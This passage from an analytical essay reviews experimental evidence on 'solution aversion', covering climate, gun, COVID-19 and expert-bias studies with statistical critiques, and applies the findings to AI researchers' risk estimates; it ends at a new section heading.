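Study 4 tested whether liberals do the same, using violence by home intruders as the problem. Campbell and Kay recruited 198 people (Duke University gives the largest sample as 188) and presented either tighter or looser gun laws as the remedy. Supporters of gun control rated the violence at 0.21 on a severity scale when the remedy was tighter laws and at −0.55 when it was looser laws, a gap of 0.76, which is almost a full standard deviation. Supporters of gun rights leaned the opposite way, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not clear.

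This last study matters a good deal for the theory because the people who played down home break-ins were on the left, whereas conservatives are usually thought to worry about them more. If the studies had covered only climate change and air pollution, a critic could have said that Republicans distrust environmental science and regulation for reasons particular to them. Kay concluded that no group should be regarded as simply "anti-science", because different problems have solutions that threaten different people.

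### How much Study 2 can bear

The 22% and 55% are percentages of very few people. With 40 Republicans in total, the only roughly even split that fits the published figures is 4 out of 18 in the regulation group and 12 out of 22 in the free-market group. The gap is therefore 54.5% − 22.2%, or about 32 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by chance from one sample to the next, is

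√(0.222 × 0.778 / 18 + 0.545 × 0.455 / 22) = 0.144.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 28 points, either way, so it runs from about 4 points to about 61. Study 2 is therefore compatible with a gap hardly worth mentioning and with one so large that the remedy almost entirely determines what Republicans believe.

If one more of the 18 had agreed, 5 instead of 4, the interval would have run from −3 to 56 and included zero. Even with the actual numbers, whether the gap is statistically significant depends on the test. The usual approximate test gives a probability of 0.04 of seeing a gap this large if the remedy made no difference, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives 0.054.

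The evidence for a difference between the parties is weaker still. The study had only about 40 Democrats per group, so finding no difference among them is compatible with a real difference of up to about 20 points in either direction. If 70% of Democrats agreed with the science whichever remedy they read about, the Republican gap would exceed the Democratic one by 32 points, with an interval from −2 to 67. Because that interval includes zero, Study 2 alone would not establish that the remedy affected Republicans more than Democrats.

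Small studies that find a statistically significant effect also tend to overestimate it. With 18 people in one group and 22 in the other, the gap has to reach about 30 points to be significant on the usual test. If the true gap were 15 points, any significant result would overestimate it at least twofold.

Kahan's experiment, which had more than twenty times as many participants, gives some reason to suspect this happened. The difference between 22% and 55% in Study 2 is about 0.8 standard deviations under a common conversion, and the figure for gun-control supporters in Study 4 is nearly 1. Kahan and colleagues found shifts of about 0.2. The comparison is loose, because they asked about the quality of an article and used somewhat different remedies. But it would be surprising if the true effect on people's belief in a problem were four or five times as large as the effect on their belief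 in an article about it.

Campbell and Kay's scoring adds to the uncertainty, because a large change in the percentage who agree need not mean a large change in what people expect. They counted a forecast of at least 3.2 degrees as agreement, which put someone who expected 3.1 degrees in the same group as someone who expected no warming. That cutoff was the natural choice, since 3.2 was the figure in the text, but many participants probably gave a figure close to the one they had just read. If a third of the Republicans were inclined to answer between 2.9 and 3.2 degrees, a remedy that raised every forecast by only 0.3 degrees would increase agreement by 33 points, which is the whole effect.

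Campbell and Kay also recruited their participants online, and 40 Republican volunteers may not be typical of Republicans in general. The effect could be larger or smaller among people who care more about politics, or who have known about a problem for years and already made up their minds. None of the four studies tested specialists in the subject.

### Aversion or attraction

None of the three experiments had a control group that read about the problem without a remedy. Kahan's experiment did, so we can tell that geoengineering did not reduce disagreement below its ordinary level. Study 2 has no such baseline. If 55% of Republicans would have agreed after reading the temperature statement alone, the whole gap came from aversion to one remedy, and if only 22% would have, it all came from attraction to the other.

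In Study 1, 60% of Republicans agreed with the climate science when nobody had proposed a remedy to them. That is close to the figure for the free-market group in Study 2, which hints at aversion. But the two studies used different questions and different participants, and it is easier to agree that climate change is real than that temperatures will rise by a given number of degrees. In Study 4, supporters of gun control scored further below zero after the unwelcome remedy than above zero after the welcome one. This also looks like aversion, but zero on that scale doesn't show how people would have answered without a remedy.

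To correct a biased estimate, one needs to know whether Republicans' ordinary view is the 55% or the 22%, though this matters little for showing that remedies influence belief. If it is the 55%, mentioning regulation makes them too sceptical, and one should raise their answers to offset the effect. If it is the 22%, those who read about regulation gave their usual answer, and the other group's answers need correcting.

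The remedies in Study 2 also differed in several ways. New technology sounds inventive and profitable, while a carbon tax sounds costly, so a person might prefer the first without having strong views about the role of government. Campbell and Kay also had participants evaluate the policy before reporting their belief, so someone who had just criticised a carbon tax may still have been in a critical mood when answering the next question. Study 3 partly answers this objection, because a general preference for appealing proposals shouldn't depend on how strongly people believe in free markets.

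### The authors' own caveats

Campbell and Kay presented solution aversion as only part of the explanation for political disagreement about science. They called the idea novel but also said it complements earlier theory and research, as Physics Today noted. Campbell described the contribution as bringing past work together and testing it under controlled conditions in several areas. The controlled tests improved on Kunda's design because everyone in Study 2 read about the same problem and only the proposed solution varied.

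Kay went further, saying that the more a solution threatens people, the more likely they are to deny the problem. Study 3's comparison of people with stronger and weaker free-market beliefs supports this. No experiment in the paper tested it by offering similar people a series of increasingly threatening remedies, such as a voluntary scheme, a small tax and an outright ban. Each experiment used only two remedies, so the results don't show whether belief in the problem falls steadily as the remedy becomes more threatening or drops suddenly once it becomes intolerable.

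Journalists quickly drew practical lessons from the paper, such as selling climate science to conservatives by praising green business. Chris Mooney of the Washington Post thought the study strengthened the case that conservatives reject climate science because of its supposed policy implications, but he warned against assuming that this strategy would work. It is much easier to change someone's answer to one question a few minutes after they read a short text than to change a belief they have heard friends and favourite politicians repeat for years.

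Duke University reported that the researchers wanted larger samples and more specific methods, and acknowledged that other factors affect how people see the policy implications of science. Study 2 had 40 Republicans. By a rough calculation, an experimenter would need about 320, with 160 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, such as 30% agreement against 45%.

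## Later and larger tests

Nobody appears to have published an exact replication of Campbell and Kay's climate experiment with the few hundred Republicans it needs. Replications are rare in psychology, making up just over 1% of the articles in the field's top 100 journals according to *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, itself a replication. The evidence since 2014 therefore comes mostly from experiments that borrow part of the original design, and from two large registered reports on related questions.

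### The same design applied to COVID-19

The closest successor is *Not My Pandemic* (2021), a Covid-19 study by a team from Texas Tech University and SUNY Buffalo. In September 2020 they recruited 611 Americans, about half of them Republicans, and showed each person one of two one-minute videos. One stressed strict government policies against the virus, and the other stressed market competition. Both ended with the same expert forecasts of 280,000 American deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own forecasts for each case on a slider from 200,000 to 600,000.

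This design has two advantages over the climate experiment. The slider recorded how far each person departed from the experts, whereas Campbell and Kay recorded only whether people agreed with them. The forecasts were also conditional on whether people were following the guidelines, so a participant who came to think strict rules were more likely had little reason to change either answer.

Neither video changed the average forecast. Conservatives and strong believers in free markets gave higher forecasts after the market video than after the government one, while liberals gave about the same forecasts after both. Solution aversion predicts this interaction, but it appeared in only two of the team's four tests. It appeared for conservatism only in the forecast with guidelines, and for belief in free markets only in the forecast without them. Conservatism and belief in free markets overlap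 a good deal, so a robust effect should have appeared more consistently.

The sample was also still small. The team dropped 173 people who failed attention checks or didn't finish, which left 206 Republicans, or roughly 103 per video. A test with groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the shift Kahan's team found with geoengineering. Everyone watched a video about some remedy, so the result could reflect attraction to markets as easily as aversion to government.

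In research described by Heterodox Academy, an American association of academics, people's political goals also predicted how threatening they found the virus. Of six political goals, those about government-imposed social distancing best explained why conservatives worried less than liberals. Heterodox Academy points out that attraction to the rules also fits this pattern, since liberals who wanted them may have magnified the threat. Reverse causation fits too, because people frightened of a virus have good reason to want distancing rules.

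### Giving people a remedy they like

If dislike of regulation makes conservatives doubt climate change, a remedy they like should make them doubt it less. Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma tested this in 2017 by comparing a free-market message with one about religious values and one about the scientific consensus. Graham Dixon told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the free-market message "possibly can improve conservative beliefs about climate change". The other two had little effect on conservatives. Dixon argued that climate policy threatens people's belief in free markets but not their religion, so only the free-market message addressed the threat.

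However, the free-market message changed more than the remedy. West, in *Consensus Messaging vs. Message Targeting in Science Communication*, quotes the paper's description of it as a testimonial from a scientist, Dr. Hoffmann, who supported a free-market solution. The text drew on climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe's speeches to conservative audiences and credited deregulation with increasing the supply of renewable energy in Arizona. Conservative readers therefore learned that the scientist shared some of their politics, which gave them a reason to trust him about the climate whatever they thought of the remedy. Dixon also warned that such messages might backfire with liberals.

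*Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) came closer to testing the mechanism, although it wasn't designed to study solution aversion. In early 2014 the researchers gave each of 1,591 Americans one of ten invented news articles. Some articles argued at length that cutting emissions would benefit the economy, national security or public health, or would fulfil the Christian duty to care for creation. The control article said only that scientists and others were calling for cuts. Half of the articles also contained a short passage of common climate-denial claims.

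The economic argument improved people's opinion of the remedy. Its readers rated the effect of emission cuts on the economy 1.16 points higher on a seven-point scale than the control group did, or 0.83 points higher when the article included the denial passage. The security argument raised ratings of the effect on national security by nearly as much. But none of the four arguments significantly raised belief in climate change, belief in the science or awareness of the consequences. Support for cutting emissions was the only general attitude that improved, and only after the economic argument.

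This result is difficult for solution aversion to explain. Campbell and Kay had suggested that Republicans doubt the science partly because they expect the solutions to damage the economy. McCright and colleagues improved people's expectations about the economic effects, but belief in climate change didn't increase. Participants' beliefs could still be changed, since the denial passage, only 142 words long, lowered all four general attitudes, including belief in climate change. On their figures, it reduced that belief by about 0.6 points among the most conservative participants and hardly at all among the most liberal.

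Still, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, although its result makes a large average effect unlikely. The published standard errors imply that the economic argument shifted opinion of the remedy by about 0.7 standard deviations. If belief in the problem rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation that opinion of the remedy improves, the argument should have raised belief by about 0.2. Roughly 320 people read each argument, counting those who also read the denial passage, and groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22. The sample also leaned liberal, while solution aversion predicts a change mainly among conservatives.

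Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, also found no overall effect from presenting climate change as a matter of security, human rights or the environment. In some cases, Republicans came to see climate policy as less important. But the messages described the consequences of warming rather than the remedy, and the study measured how important people thought climate policy was rather than what they believed about the problem, so it mainly shows that appeals designed to win people over can fail.

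### Asking for sacrifice

The best support for solution aversion since 2014 comes from a test of remedies that require people to change their own behaviour. In *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020) gave 1,915 Americans messages about climate change that recommended either voluntary changes in behaviour or new laws. Some messages came from a "climate scientist" and others from an unnamed source. Whichever source it came from, the advice about behaviour made people less willing to cut their own emissions or support candidates who favour climate action. It also reduced their belief that climate change is speeding up and their trust in climate scientists.

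Risa Palm told Grist, an environmental news site, that the reaction was much stronger among Republicans than among Democrats, and that messages about policy "didn’t have this kind of negative effect". Her explanation, which is close to Campbell and Kay's, is that people may deny a problem when they dislike the solutions or feel that their freedom is under threat. But in the 2014 experiments government regulation put Republicans off, whereas here messages about laws did not have that effect and tips about using less hot water did.

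The two could be reconciled if people react to what a remedy would demand of them personally. The laws in Palm's messages would limit carbon emissions, stop deforestation or raise fuel standards for cars, and most of that burden falls on companies. Laws that affect daily life may provoke people more. Popular Science's *Why forcing people to go green can backfire* describes a study of more than 3,000 Germans in which policies that force lifestyle changes, such as bans on driving in city centres, could weaken people's green values. But someone can care less about the environment without doubting that the planet is warming.

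Reactance, the tendency to push back against pressure, explains Palm's result at least as well as solution aversion does. The University of Hamburg's *When communication meets reactance* reports a 2026 study by Bilfinger and colleagues that found the same division between personal advice and policy as Palm did. People saw appeals to change their own behaviour as a greater threat to their autonomy than messages about political measures, and they responded with anger and counter-arguments.

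Readers may also have judged the danger by the size of the remedy. Someone who assumes that experts propose remedies in proportion to the danger might reasonably conclude from advice to take shorter showers that climate change isn't very urgent, even if they don't dislike the advice. The religious studies scholar Sarah McFarland Taylor told Grist that such tips are "absurd" next to the scale of the problem. The stronger reaction among Republicans counts somewhat against this explanation, since both parties read the same advice.

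### Twenty dollars from a climate charity

In the first of the two registered reports, *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested whether people doubt climate science to excuse their own selfishness, a motive often confused with solution aversion. They recruited 4,000 US adults who resembled the population in age, sex, income, region and education.

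About 800 of these people learned that $20 would go to a climate charity unless they chose to keep it. Another 800 or so could only decide how to divide $20 between two climate charities. Both groups then got a surprise question about how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and they could earn up to $4 for an accurate guess. Stoetzer and Zimmermann predicted that the first group would guess a higher number, because somebody who has just taken money from a climate charity would feel better if the science looked shaky.

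About 41% of that group took the money, but the guesses didn't move as predicted. People who could keep the $20 guessed that 33.3 scientists in 100 had doubts, and the others guessed 35.6. The difference is −2.2 points (95% confidence interval −5.3 to 0.8), which is hard to reconcile with an average self-serving shift of more than 0.8 points. If the motive to distort affected only the guesses of people who took the money, their average shift could have been up to about 2 points (0.8 / 0.41).

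The people who refused the money complicate this calculation. Giving up $20 for the climate might make someone take the science more seriously, which would lower their guess. Suppose refusers lowered their guesses by 6 points and takers raised theirs by 3. The average would then change by 0.41 × 3 − 0.59 × 6 = −2.3 points, almost exactly what Stoetzer and Zimmermann observed. They looked into this only after seeing the results, and found that the median guess was 5 points lower in the group facing temptation. That would fit, but it is only weak evidence that distortions in opposite directions cancelled out.

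Two more comparisons failed to support the predictions. When participants chose between an accurate video and one that played down climate change, 49.7% of those who could take the money picked the slanted one, compared with 51.5% of those who couldn't. A fifth group knew about the choice of video before deciding whether to take the money, so they could have planned to use the slanted video as an excuse. About 44% of them took the $20, compared with 41% of people who didn't know, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

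Insensitive questions can't explain these results, because the control groups showed clear party differences. Democrats guessed 13 fewer doubting scientists than Republicans did, and 39% of Democrats chose the slanted video, compared with 60% of Republicans. A weak motive might explain the results. A computer picked only one participant in ten for payment, so taking the $20 was worth about $2 on average. It was worth only about $1 to the people who guessed about scientists, because the computer carried out either their decision about the money or the payment for their guess, but not both. Many people may not need to change their beliefs about climate science to feel comfortable taking so little. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that harming the climate may be socially acceptable enough to need no excuse. They also suggest that loyalty to a political group matters more than self-interest.

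The experiment counts against the idea that people revise their view of the science whenever they profit from ignoring it. It provides almost no evidence about solution aversion, because no participant read that climate change would require a tax, a ban or a new technology. The question also concerned what scientists think, and a person can know that scientists agree and still believe they are wrong. For AI, the result is a reason not to assume that a financial stake by itself distorts someone's beliefs, though a researcher's shares may be worth far more than a dollar or two.

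### The most-cited climate messages

The second registered report, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, is the largest study in this literature. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replication studies of three highly cited messaging strategies, with 3,216 participants in total, and found limited evidence that these strategies persuade people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies against one another on 13,544 Americans.

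Six of the ten messages had statistically significant effects of 1 to 4 percentage points on several attitudes. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that messages about the scientific consensus had the largest effect on belief that the world has warmed over the past century, but strengthened it by only a few points. The messages were about as persuasive to Republicans as to Democrats. Voelkel and colleagues regard this as evidence against theories that predict a message designed for one group will work much better on that group.

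Campbell and Kay are among the paper's 25 authors, so their free-market message may have been one of the ten. Neither the abstract nor Reinhart and Pobis's account lists all the messages, so the study can't yet count as a direct test of solution aversion. If the message was included, the finding of little difference between the parties counts against the theory, under which a market-friendly remedy should reassure Republicans and leave Democrats roughly where they were. If it wasn't, the study is still a useful guide to how far a short text can move people on this subject.

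The 2014 effect looks implausibly large compared with the megastudy's results. If Republicans make up 40% of a sample, a rise of 33 points among them alone, the size of Campbell and Kay's gap, would raise the sample's average by 13 points. That is more than three times the strongest effect in the megastudy. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2014 gap is between two remedies, but even half of it would raise the average by more than 6 points.

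Other summaries of climate persuasion point to similarly small effects. Rode (2022) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that consensus messages improve climate attitudes by 0.09 standard deviations, with no significant difference between the parties. This is hard to reconcile with Dixon's finding that such messages have little effect on conservatives, and the pooled result deserves more weight than a single study. In *Insights from 76 Climate Persuasion Tests*, Rolfe-Redding, Rode and Benedict estimate that a message changes one mind for every 43 people who see it, an average effect of about 2.3 percentage points. They add that free-market policies and conservative messengers may be among the better ways to persuade conservatives, but they had too little data to tell which approach works best.

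All of these studies test persuasion, and most of the messages argued for the problem directly. They don't show what happens when a text describes the problem and then adds a remedy the reader hates. In McCright's experiment, the denial passage weakened belief more than the friendly messages strengthened it, and a threatening remedy could in principle do the same. Nobody appears to have tested this directly in a large registered report.

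### How large the effect is in the public

The first premise of the case against the published estimates is that people discount problems whose remedies they dislike. This is probably true of some people some of the time. Experiments on climate, air pollution, crime and COVID-19 have found differences in the predicted direction, and Palm's study found that an unwelcome request can reduce belief in a problem. But the studies most like the original are small and often allow another explanation, and the larger tests give no reason to expect an effect close to the size of the one reported in 2014.

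Among people who dislike a remedy, reading about it once plausibly has an effect of between zero and about 0.2 standard deviations on their belief in the problem. The top of the range comes from Kahan's experiment with 2,829 people, still the largest of these studies to compare a welcome remedy with an unwelcome one, although it measured trust in an article rather than belief in the problem. When about half of people accept a claim, 0.2 standard deviations is roughly 8 percentage points. An effect of that size among 40% of the public would change the overall average by about 3 points, which is within the megastudy's range of 1 to 4 points. The range includes zero because no large registered experiment has isolated the effect, and because McCright and colleagues improved people's opinion of the remedy without changing their belief in the problem.

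A reasonable guess within that range is 2 to 4 points, since a remedy mentioned in passing is unlikely to move belief much further than messages written to change it. The effect could be larger in people who have spent years arguing against a remedy, but these experiments measured beliefs shortly after people read a single text or watched a single video.

The same effect moves a low probability by fewer percentage points. A fall from 50% to 46% multiplies the odds by 0.85, and a fall from 50% to 42% by 0.72. If dislike of a pause changed the odds by the same factors in someone who would otherwise put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, their answer would drop to 8.6% or 7.4%, respectively. An effect of this size could not by itself explain why one researcher says 1% and another 10%.

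## Whether expertise protects against it

Nearly all participants in those experiments were members of the public with no training in the subject they were judging. Researchers have also studied bias in several kinds of expert, but seldom bias caused by dislike of a proposed remedy. Two hypotheses about how expertise affects bias predict opposite results.

The discipline hypothesis is that training teaches people to notice what matters in a case and ignore the rest. Strong chess players, for example, beat weaker ones by recognising good positions at a glance, a skill learned over thousands of hours of play, rather than by calculating more moves ahead. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) adopt the idea that professional judgement in general works this way from Howard Margolis, who studied expert judgements of risk. If so, experts focus on the relevant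 facts without dwelling on the irrelevant ones that would draw a lay person's attention.

The excuse hypothesis is that skill mainly helps people defend what they already want to believe. A good reasoner can find a flaw in an unwelcome study that a less able reader would miss. Kahan and colleagues cite several studies in which the people most given to careful, analytical thinking were also the most politically divided over issues such as climate change and gun control. Judges score 1.23 on average on one test of such thinking, compared with about 0.65 for the general public. If the excuse hypothesis is right, judges should therefore be more biased than the public.

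### Judges, lawyers and students

Kahan and colleagues compared 253 American state judges with 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. All of them decided two invented cases as if they were judges. In the first, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were helping migrants cross the border illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence. In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre without knowing that this was a crime. The centre supported abortion in one version and opposed it in the other. The details that varied were legally irrelevant, but people with different values could be expected to care about them.

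The public's verdicts depended a good deal on who the defendants were. Among hierarchical individualists, who tend to oppose illegal immigration, 77% found against the people helping migrants but only 41% against the fence builders. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. Across both cases, members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that verdict suited their values (±6, at 95% confidence). The estimate was 12 points for students (±14), 2 for lawyers (±14) and −5 for judges (±12).

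This is good evidence that judges resist a large bias, but the study could have missed a small one. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the judges' results were 20 times more likely if judges had no bias than if they had a bias of 10 points, but only about three times more likely than if they had a bias of 5 points. The study can't rule out an effect in judges as small as the 2 to 4 points that solution aversion probably causes in the public.

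Each judge read a randomly assigned version of a case, so the judges' own choices can't explain why the two versions drew similar rulings. But people don't become judges at random, and those who can set their sympathies aside may be more likely to become one, which could explain why judges differ from the public. The students' results don't settle whether training makes the difference, because their margin of error includes both zero and the public's 22 points.

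When the same participants rated the seriousness of various risks, however, judges and lawyers were about as divided by their values over global warming and the legalisation of marijuana as the public was. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgement protects people only while they are doing the work they trained for. Their evidence that it protects people during that work is stronger than their evidence that it fails to elsewhere, because the risk ratings involved no experiment. Judges with different values may have read different newspapers and drawn honest conclusions from them. Still, if legal training gave judges a general immunity to bias, it would have brought them closer together on these questions. It also didn't drive them further apart than the public, which counts against a strong version of the excuse hypothesis.

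A 1999 study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues describe, suggests that even within the law, the protection expertise gives depends on the kind of question. Redding and Reppucci gave judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters murder. When participants decided whether a court should admit the research as evidence, the students' rulings followed their politics but the judges' did not. When asked whether the research should settle the constitutionality of the death penalty, both groups gave answers that followed their politics. Rules of evidence govern admissibility fairly closely, while the constitutional question leaves much more to the person deciding. Kahan and colleagues point out that the constitutional question properly involves values, so the judges' disagreement over it need not be bias.

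None of this tested solution aversion directly. The invented cases varied whose side a ruling would help, so they tested identity-protective reasoning. The judges had no money at stake, and the remedies were the same in both versions.

### Toxicologists and their employers

The best-known evidence on experts with something at stake comes from toxicologists, who assess whether chemicals are poisonous. If a chemical is found to cause cancer, a government may restrict it, which hurts the company that makes it. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey they published in 1992 (Neil under the surname Kraus). In the survey, 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology took part. One question was whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that it will do so in humans. Toxicologists in industry were far less likely to agree than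 those in universities or government.

The team repeated the survey with 150 toxicologists in Canada in 1993 and 312 in Britain in 1994. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) gives the American and Canadian figures by employer, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) gives the British ones. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

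| Country | Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Canada | Animal reactions predict human reactions | 68.2 | 71.7 | 68.4 |
| Canada | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Britain | Animal reactions predict human reactions | 51.7 | 36.9 | 50.0 |
| Britain | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 |

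Industry toxicologists in Canada trusted animal tests in general about as much as everyone else did, and those in Britain trusted them more than university toxicologists did. They became unusually sceptical only when a test had found cancer. Among Canadian toxicologists working in industry, agreement fell by 26 points from the general statement to the one about cancer, compared with 13 points among those in universities. This is what one would expect if people judged a method by whether they liked its results.

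Agreement may also have fallen for reasons other than bias. Laboratories give animals huge doses, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists agreed that some cancers in these studies arise only because the doses are so high. A toxicologist can therefore trust animal tests in general and still doubt a positive result. This explains why agreement fell, but not why it fell further among industry toxicologists. Experience with industrial products might give them better reasons for doubt, since the Canadian industry toxicologists had done more product testing and worked more with human subjects than the others had.

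The gap between industry and universities also shrank with each survey, from 27 points to 16 and then 10. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives 95% confidence intervals of about −4 to 36 points in Canada and −4 to 23 in Britain. Neither gap is convincing alone, but together they average about 12 points, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

Selection could account for much of this. Someone who thinks most chemicals are harmless will be happier working for a chemical company than someone who thinks they are poisoning us. The groups differed in other ways too. In Britain, women made up 38% of the university toxicologists but only 23% of those in industry, and they were more likely than men to accept that cancer in animals predicts cancer in humans. If women were 20 points more likely to agree, the difference in their numbers alone would produce 3 of the 10 points. Slovic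 and colleagues say that finding the causes of the employer effect will take research designed for the purpose.

The surveys also show how much room there was for bias. The Canadian and British toxicologists read a table of results from four experiments on rats and mice and rated the evidence in each that an unnamed chemical caused cancer. Only eight people in each country agreed with the official expert panel on all four. When experts read the same table so differently, an interest can affect their conclusions without anyone making an obvious mistake. Neil and colleagues call the employer effect "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity".

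Nuclear waste divides scientists in a similar way. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those in federal organisations, private laboratories or business consulting. Again, people chose both their field and their employer. Scientists in different disciplines also know different things, since a physicist may understand better how to contain radiation and a biologist what it does to a cell.

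An experimenter can rule out selection by assigning interests at random. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman did this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), where participants played auditors working for either the buyer or the seller of a company. Their valuations favoured their client even in private judgements for which they had an incentive to be accurate, which suggests that they believed the slanted figures. Because the participants were playing a part, the study is stronger evidence that having a client can distort judgement than that an auditor's training fails to prevent it.

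### Researchers who choose their own methods

Scientists also have to decide how to analyse their data, and different defensible choices can lead to different answers. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used an earlier experiment to examine whether researchers' politics affect these choices. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams first said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then received the same survey data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. They produced 1,253 estimates of the effect, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

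Teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams against it tended to find the reverse. The average difference was small in the raw data but more than doubled once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' backgrounds, especially their disciplines. The adjusted difference was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five choices of method accounted for about two-thirds of the difference, including whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the number arriving each year.

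Other researchers soon disputed the result. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that it depends on a coding error that in effect left out 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. When those points are restored, the effect is no longer statistically significant. It also disappears with the outcome measure and weighting that Breznau used in an earlier paper on the same data. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports no ideological effect in 81 of 84 alternative models. Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 models themselves and found an effect in 88% of them, by a lenient standard of significance. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that their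 conclusions need no correction.

The original analysis of the experiment found that researchers' characteristics didn't explain their results, but it compared teams that had made the same analytical choices. Borjas and Breznau are right that this comparison would hide any effect politics had by influencing those choices. However, only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, and Borjas and Breznau's finding is too fragile to rely on because it depends on how one codes four teams. The study measured attitudes to a policy, which brings it closer to solution aversion than the studies of judges and toxicologists. But it didn't assign those attitudes at random, and a researcher may want tougher immigration laws because they already think immigration does harm.

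Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments on peer review that are more informative because they randomly varied a study's conclusion. In the first, Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two versions of a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a university building. The versions differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when the activists had higher well-being. In the second, Finseraas and colleagues gave Norwegian researchers an invented study of relations between a majority and a minority group. The researchers rated the same design more highly when the conclusion suited left-liberal views.

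This is a problem for the discipline hypothesis, because assessing research is part of a researcher's job. Kahan and colleagues had suggested that climate scientists and other risk experts would probably resist identity-protective reasoning in their own field, as judges do, though they added that "discount does not mean dismiss". The peer-review results suggest that working in one's own field isn't always enough to prevent such reasoning. Tappin and colleagues' objection about prior beliefs applies here too, but the Norwegian researchers rated the study's design, and the quality of a design doesn't depend on whether the result is surprising.

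### When experts do better

Comparing these groups suggests that three conditions help experts resist bias. No study varied these conditions experimentally, so the evidence is indirect.

Clear rules seem to matter most. Judges agreed across political lines when they interpreted a statute or ruled on evidence, where the profession largely agrees on which considerations count. Toxicologists had no comparable rules for inferring human risk from a tumour in a rat, and their answers varied with their employer. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values influence scientists particularly at the limits of their expertise, which is where clear rules tend to be lacking.

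Quick feedback makes trained intuition reliable. Chess players lose games, and doctors sometimes find out that a diagnosis was wrong. On Margolis's account, experts gradually learn what to look for by going over their successes and failures during training. A toxicologist who wrongly dismisses a cancer risk may never find out, because the cancers appear decades later and have many possible causes.

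The effect of accountability is harder to assess. Judges usually explain their decisions in public and know that a higher court may overturn them. In Kahan's experiment they faced neither check, so any benefit from accountability must have come from habit. The immigration experiment is weak evidence that outside review can help. Other researchers scored each team's methods without seeing its results or knowing who was on the team, so they couldn't favour a particular conclusion. They gave the most politically committed teams lower marks than the moderate teams.

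AI risk forecasting has very little agreed method, feedback or review. Machine learning has fairly clear rules for measuring how well a model performs a task, but no agreed method for turning those measurements into a probability of human extinction. Forecasters can check their predictions about next year's AI within a year, but they get no usable feedback on forecasts of extinction. No one reviews the reasoning behind a survey answer before the answer goes into the average.

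A machine-learning researcher who estimates the chance of human extinction from AI is therefore more like a judge giving an opinion on marijuana than one interpreting a statute. The question concerns the researcher's own technology, but answering it also requires guesses about politics, companies and war, which their training did not prepare them to make. Researchers who specialise in AI safety have thought about the question for longer, but they get no more feedback on their estimates than their colleagues.

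### The second premise

No study in this literature presented experts with the same problem, randomly varied the remedy, and measured how serious they thought the problem was. The premise that experts discount problems whose remedies they dislike is therefore plausible but untested. Evidence on related questions suggests that expertise can curb a large bias where rules are clear, but gives no reason to expect much protection where they are not.

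The most sensible starting assumption is that AI researchers are about as susceptible to solution aversion as the public, neither less because of their training nor more because of their skill at argument. If so, a single text about an unwelcome remedy would lower a 10% risk estimate to no less than about 7.4%.

A career in an industry might shift an expert's judgement more than a single text does, and the gap between toxicologists in industry and those in universities gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the whole gap was bias, not selection, and that the same bias would change the odds an expert gives for an AI catastrophe in the same proportion. The British gap would then turn an answer of 10% into 6.8%, and the American gap would turn it into 3.2%. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of each gap must come from who chose to work where.

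## Which remedies threaten which AI experts

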